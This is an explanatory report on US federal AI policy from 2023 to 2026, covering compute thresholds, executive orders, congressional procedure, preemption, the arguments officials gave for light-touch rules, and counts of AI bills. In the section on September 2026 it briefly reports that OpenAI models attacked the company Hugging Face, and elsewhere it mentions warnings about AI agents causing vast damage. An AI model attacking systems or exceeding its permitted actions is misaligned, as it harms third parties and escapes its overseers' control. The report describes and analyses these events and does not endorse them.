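# Why US federal AI regulation has favoured minimal rules, and what happened to the safety bills

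## How the federal government can regulate AI, and the main events since 2023

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, though proposals for one go back to 2023. In October 2023 the law firm Covington counted three versions of a comprehensive AI regime in Congress and thought that some narrower AI legislation would probably pass soon (*U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2023). On 4 December 2026 Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals aimed specifically at the most advanced models, none of which had become law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

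Congress did act on AI in other ways. According to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff at the Congressional Research Service, members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of them by May 2025, most on specific subjects. Several states went further and passed safety laws for advanced models, which Congress has not done.

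### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. "Near the limit" is too vague for companies to know whether a law covers them, so most frontier laws use the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the total number of FLOP above which a law's duties begin. It measures total operations, not speed. A cluster that performed 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

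*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the training compute thresholds in US and European AI rules. Most US state bills use 10^26 FLOP, a figure taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 FLOP. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, so the European threshold covered about six times as many models. California and New York narrow the group further by covering only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

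People disagree about how well compute works as a proxy for danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter state bill in 2024, one of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses classified tests instead of compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers by testing their ability to attack and defend computer systems. This measures danger more directly, but makes it harder for companies to predict which models will be covered. A company can calculate its own FLOP, but has to ask the government how its model did on a classified test.

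### Light-touch regulation and three stronger designs

Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, voluntary commitments and industry standards, and adds few new binding duties. A hypothetical company illustrates what this policy leaves out. It has billions of dollars in revenue and has just trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The company found in its own tests that the model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software, and it wants to release the model in 30 days.

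Under the light-touch approach, a company may release a model on schedule without telling any official beforehand. Federal law still punishes anyone who uses the model to break into a computer, and agencies can still enforce existing statutes. Order 14409 invites the company to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, but the company may decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme misses whatever the major developers choose to keep out of it. The CSIS commentary *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the administration briefly considered licensing before settling on this approach.

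Under a somewhat stronger design, which the California and New York laws follow, the company must already have published a safety framework, meaning its plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. It must apply that plan to the flaw-finding ability it has discovered. After release, it must report serious incidents, in California typically within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state can penalise the company for breaking these duties, but the company writes the plan and still chooses the release date.

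Under a mandatory independent audit, an outside evaluator would examine the model, or the company's handling of it, so the company could no longer rely on its own tests alone. CSIS found this the most vulnerable to removal of the common provisions. Legislators in both California and New York included a version in their bills but removed it before enactment, while Illinois kept it. An audit alone doesn't stop a release, but it produces a finding that a regulator, a court or a newspaper can use.

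Under licensing, the company must apply to the government and may not release until the government approves. If the review takes 90 days, our imagined release slips by two months, and a refusal stops it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three proposals pending in December 2026, takes this form. In a halfway arrangement, a company may release by default but the government can block it. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals contain some kind of blocking power.

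### Three routes to a federal rule

Congress can impose binding duties on frontier AI developers by passing a new law, a federal agency can do so under an existing law, and the president can do so within narrow limits.

A statute is the federal government's most powerful means of regulating AI, because Congress can use it to create new duties, set penalties, fund a regulator and override state law.

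An agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it authority over the subject. It must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out the steps an agency takes before it acts and lets courts review the result. Congress wrote the existing statutes for other purposes, and none of them gives an agency broad authority over the development of AI. Officials can still do a lot with a narrow power. On 12 June 2026, for example, the government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to bar people who were not US citizens from two models made by the developer Anthropic.

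An executive order is an instruction from the president, chiefly to the executive branch. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. An order can therefore tell the National Security Agency to design a test, but it cannot make a company take the test unless a statute already allows the government to require it. Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

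Executive orders are quick to issue and give the administration an occasion to reach agreements with companies. President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026, and the administration unveiled an accord with the industry the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Days later, Trump announced a White House task force on AI, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In practice, it has become harder to distinguish between inviting companies to cooperate and ordering them to. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

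### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill with little effort, so the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of how close Congress is to acting. For example, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it as a national system of transparency, independent audits and incident reports.

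The later stages are much harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides which of its many bills get attention. If the chair takes one up, members amend it at a meeting called a markup and vote by majority on whether to report it to the full chamber. A reported bill joins a calendar, but the chamber may never take it up.

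In the House, majority-party leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires two-thirds of those voting to pass a bill, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. Otherwise, the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls nine to four, sets special terms for considering the bill, and a simple majority can pass it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

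Senators can debate most questions without limit, and a simple majority cannot make them stop. The Senate can end debate through a process called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree, usually 60 senators, debate ends within a fixed time. Forty-one senators can therefore hold up a bill that 59 support. They can do this twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Senate leaders also influence whether a bill gets a vote. In September 2026, two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were publicly pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

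Both chambers must then pass identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so the president's view usually shapes a bill long before it reaches the White House. A bill must complete all these steps within one two-year Congress. Unpassed bills from 2023 and 2024 lapsed in January 2025, and those still pending in December 2026 had about a month left.

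Members can get around some of these hurdles by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Nearly half of the AI laws in the Congressional Research Service count were provisions in defence or spending bills. Another way is budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal legislation that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority.

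### Preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into two kinds. Express preemption occurs when a statute explicitly overrides state law. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that it overrides state law, either because federal rules fill the whole field or because the state law conflicts with them.

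A state law can conflict with a federal law even when a company can obey both. Suppose federal law required our imagined company to undergo one audit a year and a state required four. The company could satisfy both laws with four audits. A court might still strike down the state rule if it concluded that Congress meant one audit to be the maximum, but it would let the rule stand if Congress meant one to be the minimum. Much of the fight over federal AI law is about whether federal requirements should be a maximum or a minimum. Supporters of preemption want one national rule and expert federal regulators, while opponents value state experiments and think state governments answer more directly to their citizens.

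A bill can also preempt state laws without replacing them. A moratorium here means a federal bar on making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium through budget reconciliation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). Related language also failed to get into that year's National Defense Authorization Act (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026). President Trump then issued an executive order. Because a president cannot simply cancel state laws (Loeb & Loeb, *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"*, 2025), the order relied on indirect means such as lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

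### Main events, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer presents a framework for AI legislation | Covington |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | McGuireWoods Consulting |
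| September 2025 | California enacts S.B. 53, a frontier transparency law | CSIS |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Loeb & Loeb |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Order 14409, with a voluntary framework for frontier models | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | An export-control directive limits access to two Anthropic models | CSIS |
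| 23 July 2026 | Representative Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act | Ripon Advance |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House unveils a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord | Robles |
| October 2026 | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | CBS News |
| Week to 4 December 2026 | Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act appear | Hashim and colleagues |

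### Candidate explanations

There are six main explanations for the lack of a federal statute regulating AI, and they are hard to separate because the same person often gives several at once. For example, at a single press conference in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on developing AI would make the country lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

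- Officials may sincerely believe that light-touch policy is better on its merits, because existing law is adequate and new rules would slow innovation.
- Rivalry with China may make rules look too risky, even to people who would otherwise want them.
- The companies that would bear the duties may have used lobbying and campaign money to prevent them. If so, bills should tend to advance or stall according to what those companies want.
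- Congress may simply find it difficult to pass any law. In that case AI bills with little organised opposition should mostly fail too.
- Members who agree on federal duties may still split over state powers. Roll Call reported that preemption had made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety advocates and certain Democrats.
- Political pressure may have been too low. Voters can tell a pollster that they favour regulation and then choose their representatives on other grounds.

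## The reasons presidents and congressional leaders have given

The usual arguments for light-touch regulation predate frontier models. The Clinton administration made several of them about online shopping in 1997, and presidents of both parties have reused them since. President Biden's administration moved furthest from them, but even its main executive order required little of companies.

### What each administration ordered, and why

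In 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a strategy for an online market that officials thought could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The White House wanted governments to encourage industry to regulate itself and, where they had to legislate, to keep the law "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". This was largely because the technology was changing so quickly that rules, especially those written for one particular technology, would probably be out of date by the time a government enacted them. Officials also hoped to discourage other governments from imposing licences and new taxes before such measures became common.

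In a memorandum, Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). By November 1998 the White House had used the phrase itself, in a joint statement with Australia saying that governments should rely on a "light touch" where regulation was necessary (White House, 1998). The 1997 strategy did leave room for exceptions. It accepted that markets and self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments in the longer term, and that government might have to step in to keep payment systems sound.

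Trump's first administration applied similar thinking to AI. In November 2020 the White House budget director, Vought (2020), issued *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, usually known as M-21-06, which told agencies how to decide whether to regulate private uses of AI. Before proposing a rule, an agency had to identify a specific problem, consider whether existing rules or voluntary standards could deal with it, and estimate costs and benefits, in money where possible. It also had to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. Vought warned against "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", because the public would lose the benefits of AI and the country might lose its lead.

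M-21-06 is less hostile to regulation than this suggests. Vought wrote that rules which reduce accidents can build public trust and so help the industry grow. He accepted that existing law might leave it unclear who was liable for an AI's decision, and an appendix raised the risk that a system could pursue its goals in ways people had not intended. The think tank Brookings, in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, called the guidance reasoned but worried about its long-term effect on regulation. The guidance covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks, so it was not a policy for frontier models.

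Biden's first major step on frontier models was voluntary too. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on the models' abilities and limits. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. Eight more companies joined that September.

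The Biden administration described the companies' voluntary commitments as temporary. Officials called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge". The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force.

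Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) runs to 36 pages of the Federal Register, and most of its instructions are to government agencies. The main binding demand on AI developers is in section 4.2. There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect information from two groups:

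- Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of their safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which is a thousand times lower.
- Anyone with a very large computing cluster, able in theory to perform 10^20 operations a second, had to report its location and its total computing power.

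The hypothetical company in the previous section would have had to tell the Commerce Department that its new model could find exploitable flaws in software. It could still have released the model on day 30, because Section 4.2 set no standard that a model had to meet and gave no official the power to stop a release. But the order did point towards more regulation. For example, Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and told officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

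Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

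The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In it, officials wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Their complaint was mostly about what the order might lead to. By December 2025, Trump was calling the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan recommended repealing federal rules that hinder AI, steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and reopening some past cases at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency. It also recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers to test frontier models for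 national security risks. The plan could not compel anyone to follow these recommendations because it is not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues pointed out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025).

### The statements of September 2026

The arguments became much more heated in September 2026. OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Trump responded two days later, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and said only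 China was happy about the campaign against AI.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's position was milder and shifted with the occasion. In March he urged government to resist "the siren song of control" and to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). In June he promised a framework that would protect people without stifling innovation (Bloomberg Law, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*, 2026). On 13 September he warned against Congress "jumping in" with an emergency moratorium (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he said companies could "self-police", and on 29 September, hours before AI executives met Trump at the White House, he said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026).

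The moratorium that Johnson rejected on 15 September was a halt to AI development, not the proposed bar on state AI laws. The bipartisan bills that Roll Call described that day would have required safety plans, government testing or a way to shut a model down. A legislator could reject a general halt, as Johnson did, and still support any of these bills.

Some Republicans in the Senate were more open to legislation. Majority Leader John Thune asked for a "light touch" but said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Senator Thom Tillis disputed the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, with consequences for companies that broke them. He thought Congress could then make some of those rules law.

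### Would rules slow innovation?

Politicians rarely spell out their arguments in full. The argument about innovation, which goes back to the 1997 strategy, can be put like this:

1. Much of the benefit of AI will come from products that nobody has built yet, so a regulator cannot take them into account.
2. Binding duties add cost and delay, and detailed ones soon go out of date.
3. A government can add a missing rule later, but the public never gets back the years in which a useful product was missing.
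4. Therefore, government should add a duty only when it can show that the duty prevents more harm than it causes.

M-21-06's instruction to compare AI with what it replaces strengthens the argument. Suppose doctors miss 8% of cases of a certain cancer and an AI tool misses 5%. Among 10,000 patients with the cancer, doctors would miss 800 cases and the tool 500. A seemingly cautious rule that kept the tool off the market until it missed only 1% would lead to 300 more missed cancers for every 10,000 of these patients during the delay.

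The example works because the tool is narrow. Its errors affect one patient at a time, its performance can be compared with that of doctors, and a regulator can withdraw it. None of this is true of a frontier model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In that case, the third premise supports making rules beforehand, because a rule added afterwards would not undo the harm.

Whether the second premise holds depends on which duties a law would impose. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, including state bills, the European code and commitments that 20 leading companies signed in Seoul in 2024. Four duties appeared in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. For a company that already does these things, a law requiring them would add paperwork and the risk of penalties, but little new safety work. Licensing could cost far more.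 Economists have tried to measure how much rules slow innovation in practice.

### Would rules let China win?

This argument has been the most prominent since 2025, and it can persuade people who take the dangers of AI seriously.

1. The country that leads in frontier AI will gain a large and perhaps lasting military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough behind that a modest American slowdown could cost the United States its lead.
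3. Binding duties would slow American developers and would do nothing to slow Chinese ones.
4. Therefore, the United States should not impose them.

Someone who expects AI to be very dangerous might accept all of this, because if somebody is going to build dangerous models anyway, a democracy should build them first and learn to defend against them. The Action Plan contains a version of this argument. It predicts that the risks in American models will be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

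China already has binding AI rules, so the third premise is too simple. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. These rules are largely about controlling information, and the Interim Measures exempt models not offered to the public in China, so they are poor evidence that Beijing is guarding against catastrophe. Still, Chinese developers face mandatory steps connected with public release that most American developers do not.

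The race may also be less close than the second premise requires. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as the current global leader in data centres, computing hardware and models, and says that the country and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of chipmaking. A lead in hardware isn't decisive, because developers with less computing power can make up some of the difference with better methods or by renting chips abroad. But if chips account for much of the American lead, the United States could protect it with export controls while also requiring safety tests at home.

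The China argument is much stronger against rules that stop training than against rules that only delay releases. If an audit holds up every release by a month while the company trains its next model, the company stays a month behind where it would have been, however many models it releases. If it had to stop all training during each month-long audit, twelve audits would put it a year behind.

Supporters of the argument can reply that nobody knows how large a lead is large enough, and that rules tend to expand. This is a reasonable worry about licensing or a halt to development, but it is harder to see how it applies to a duty to protect models from theft, which would make it harder for China to catch up. Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and he wanted the government's help with international coordination. Johnson himself thought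 that Trump and President Xi needed to make commitments to each other, though he rejected a transnational regulator (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)).

### Is existing law enough?

Trump posted in September 2026 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and Johnson referred to "existing guardrails". Their argument might run:

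1. The harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, hacking and defective products, are mostly illegal already, whatever tool someone uses.
2. Courts and agencies can apply those laws to AI.
3. A special AI law would duplicate them and create conflicts about which law applies.
4. Therefore, the government should enforce the law it has.

Biden's officials agreed with much of this. Order 14110 states that using AI does not excuse anyone from their legal obligations, and it commits the government to enforcing consumer protection law. Even the voluntary commitments had some legal force, because a company that broke its public promises could face FTC enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

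But most of these laws apply after the damage is done, and often to the person who misused a model rather than the company that trained it. Lawsuits also deter a company less when the damage exceeds what it can pay. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $500 billion and the developer could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, the threat of lawsuits would give it a financial reason to account for only a tenth of the harm.

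The second premise also depends on agencies having relevant powers and being willing to use them. M-21-06 required agencies to list any statutes under which they could regulate AI. The Department of Energy's response, *M-21-06* (2021), is a single sentence reporting that the department had no information to provide. The Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations and past orders so that officials could drop or change those that unduly burdened AI innovation. That may be justified in particular cases, but it's awkward to argue that existing law makes new law unnecessary while planning to apply existing law less strictly.

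### Can companies regulate themselves?

1. Developers understand their models far better than legislators do.
2. They have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, which would cost them customers and probably bring strict regulation.
3. They can revise their own standards in weeks, while Congress takes years.
4. Therefore, the government should leave safety to them.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Johnson said that Congress was "not the expert on this subject" and mentioned on a podcast that he had never used a chatbot. The third is also plausible, given how slowly bills move through Congress.

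The second premise is incomplete, because a company can want to be careful and still be unable to afford it. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend three extra months on testing. Each makes a profit of 10 if both do the testing, and 8 if neither does, because customers trust the products less. If only one does, it makes 5 and the company that rushes makes 12. Each company therefore makes more by rushing, whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 5). Both rush and make 8, although a rule requiring both to do the testing would let each make 10.

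Johnson said that if companies wanted to slow down, "they should". This makes sense for one company acting alone, but Amodei and Altman were worried about the whole industry. Companies may ask for rules because they expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. How they respond to a specific bill is better evidence of their motives than an essay.

Officials don't always trust voluntary promises in other fields. The Action Plan recommends that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, to stop someone assembling a dangerous virus. The plan would back this requirement with enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". A supplier can save money by skipping the checks, which puts everyone else at risk, and AI developers may have a similar incentive.

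### Is it too early to know what to require?

1. Nobody can yet measure reliably how dangerous a model is or which safeguards work.
2. A law based on poor measurements will require the wrong things, and Congress will be slow to correct it.
3. The measurements will improve with time.
4. Therefore, Congress should wait.

The first premise has plenty of support, including from people who favour regulation. The companies' 2023 commitments describe safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood. Compute thresholds illustrate the second premise, because they can miss small but dangerous models.

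However, Congress learns little by waiting unless somebody collects the information, and companies have most of it. Requiring them to test models and report the results would help fill the gap described in the first premise. Biden's Order 14110 included such a reporting requirement and let the Commerce Department update the thresholds. Congress could also let an agency update thresholds, or make a law expire after a few years unless renewed. Uncertainty is a better reason to avoid detailed technical requirements than to avoid reporting.

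The argument that it is too early to regulate is also incomplete unless its supporters say when it will stop being too early. Officials made a similar point about electronic payments in 1997 and about AI in 2025. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about China. Johnson told technology leaders in March 2026 that the window for American leadership would not stay open indefinitely. If the next few years are decisive, safety rules would also matter most in those years.

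### What changed in 2025

Some of the policy barely changed. Administrations of both parties have wanted the United States to lead in AI and have promoted voluntary standards, and neither the Biden nor the Trump orders require companies to get a general licence before releasing models. Biden's order listed innovation and competition among its eight principles. Government testing also continued, under a renamed body. CSIS concluded that the Action Plan's recommendations on evaluating frontier models and understanding how they work uphold earlier US policy. On synthetic DNA, the plan is stricter than Biden's order, which had suggested that suppliers could simply attest that they followed the rules.

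Concern about conflicting state laws is also old. The Clinton administration wanted states to coordinate their taxes on internet commerce, and Vought told agencies they could sometimes use their powers against burdensome state AI laws. This concern became a campaign with the December 2025 order and the legislative recommendations of March 2026.

The largest change was that Biden's administration expected binding law to follow voluntary commitments, while Trump's treated such commitments as closer to the intended result. Trump also removed the basis for mandatory reports to the Commerce Department when he rescinded Order 14110. The list of risks changed too. Biden had made equity and civil rights one of his eight principles. Order 14179 instead called for AI free of "engineered social agendas", and the Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's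 main guide to AI risk.

In some ways, federal AI policy in 2025 returned to where it had been in 2020. The two-year movement towards binding rules that Trump reversed had produced a reporting requirement but no statute.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

These documents show how officials justified a policy, but the reasons they gave may not have caused it. A politician who opposes a bill because of a donor, a rivalry or a crowded calendar can usually still offer an argument about innovation, and may well believe it.

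Officials also choose reasons to suit an audience. Johnson gave his March 2026 speech at the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together politicians and the technology industry. He told "the people in this room" that they would benefit from the tax cuts Congress had passed, then promised to keep regulation to what was necessary. He could have believed everything he said and also wanted his listeners' support.

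The China argument doesn't always lead to the same policy. In March 2026, Johnson and four other House Republicans argued that to beat China "Congress must take action" on a national AI framework (House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026)). In September, Johnson used China to argue against a moratorium on development. The two positions are consistent, since the framework was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules. But rivalry with China can't by itself explain why Congress passed no law if the same leaders saw it as a reason to pass one.

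Another test is whether officials act as though the reason were true. Trump called AI danger a hoax, but in the same round of posts he credited his administration with stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. By then the government had temporarily restricted some of the company's models. He probably objected less to controlling AI than to having Congress or the companies decide how to do it. None of the five arguments directly supports that view of who should hold power.

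Officials were arguing for light rules in 1997 and again in 2020, before the main frontier developers had much of a presence in Washington. Those companies' lobbying can't have created the preference, though it may have helped to keep it in place, and older technology companies had their own reasons to want light rules. The timing is some evidence that officials sincerely believe in light-touch policy. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because officials were thinking about online shops in 1997 and narrow AI in 2020.

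## How many AI bills Congress has considered and where they stopped

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law. One of the roughly 190 introduced in the following Congress had become law by August 2026. This record is consistent with the minimal rules that presidents and congressional leaders were arguing for, but most bills on any subject fail, so the low count alone isn't enough to conclude that members were reluctant to regulate AI in particular.

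### Counting AI bills

There is no official definition of an AI bill. When the law firm Mintz (2023) started a tracker in September 2023, over 100 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024) mentioned AI. Mintz kept only those that were mainly about regulating AI or would create significant rules, policies or programmes for it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, lists a bill if at its core it does at least one of nine things, according to a copy of its tracker page in Longterm Wiki's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. The nine include rules that would bind companies, such as labelling requirements or liability, as well as measures that would only have the government study AI or use more of it.

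The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) had 192 entries for the 119th Congress (2025 to 2026) on 3 August 2026, counting a House bill and its matching Senate bill as one. It covers a selection of bills on consumer protection, AI developers, employment and government. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a think tank, sorts bills into five categories by intent but gives no totals.

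| Stage | 118th Congress | 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | More than 150 (Brennan Center) | 192 entries by 3 August 2026 (Steptoe) |
| Approved by a committee | At least 24 approvals in 2024 | 11 in House committees in summer 2026 (Saxena) |
| Passed by one chamber only | No total in these trackers | 10 by 3 August 2026 (Steptoe) |
| Enacted | None (Brennan Center) | 1 by 3 August 2026 (Steptoe) |

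The two columns use different definitions, so they don't show whether Congress became more or less active. The committee figures are also minimums. For 2024, they combine four groups of approvals:

- three election bills in the Senate Rules Committee in May (Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch in the lame duck* (2024))
- ten bills in Senate Commerce on 31 July (Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024))
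- nine in House Science on 11 September (FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024))
- two more in House Science later that month (MacKenzie, in *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*)

A few of these were House and Senate versions of the same proposal.

The Brennan Center's count of zero AI laws covers only the bills on its list. The Congressional Research Service counted more AI laws, partly because it included provisions inside defence and spending bills.

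Most AI bills in Congress never get past committee. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin's poster *Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?* tracked 150 bills introduced between 2017 and August 2025. Of these, 89 stalled in committee, 26 had no action after introduction, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but went no further. Three passed, none of them on AI safety. The dataset must be incomplete, since the Brennan Center found more than 150 AI bills in a single Congress.

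### What did pass

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim notifies them. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House passed it 409 to 2.

The bill had several advantages. The harm was already happening to identifiable people, many of them teenagers, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. It put duties on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but not on the companies that train AI models. Its Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, also chaired the committee responsible for it. Even so, it needed a second attempt. The committee had approved a version in July 2024, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), but that Congress ended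 before the House acted.

The DEFIANCE Act deals with almost the same harm, but it has passed only the Senate. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. In June 2024 its sponsor tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected, as Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) reported. The Senate passed the bill the following month, but the House did not act on it and the bill lapsed. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, but the House had still not passed it by that August.

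The annual defence bill has been the other main route for AI legislation. In December 2025 Congress passed a version with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Members rarely vote against the whole bill over one AI provision, and these provisions are easier to agree on because they mostly instruct the government's own agencies.

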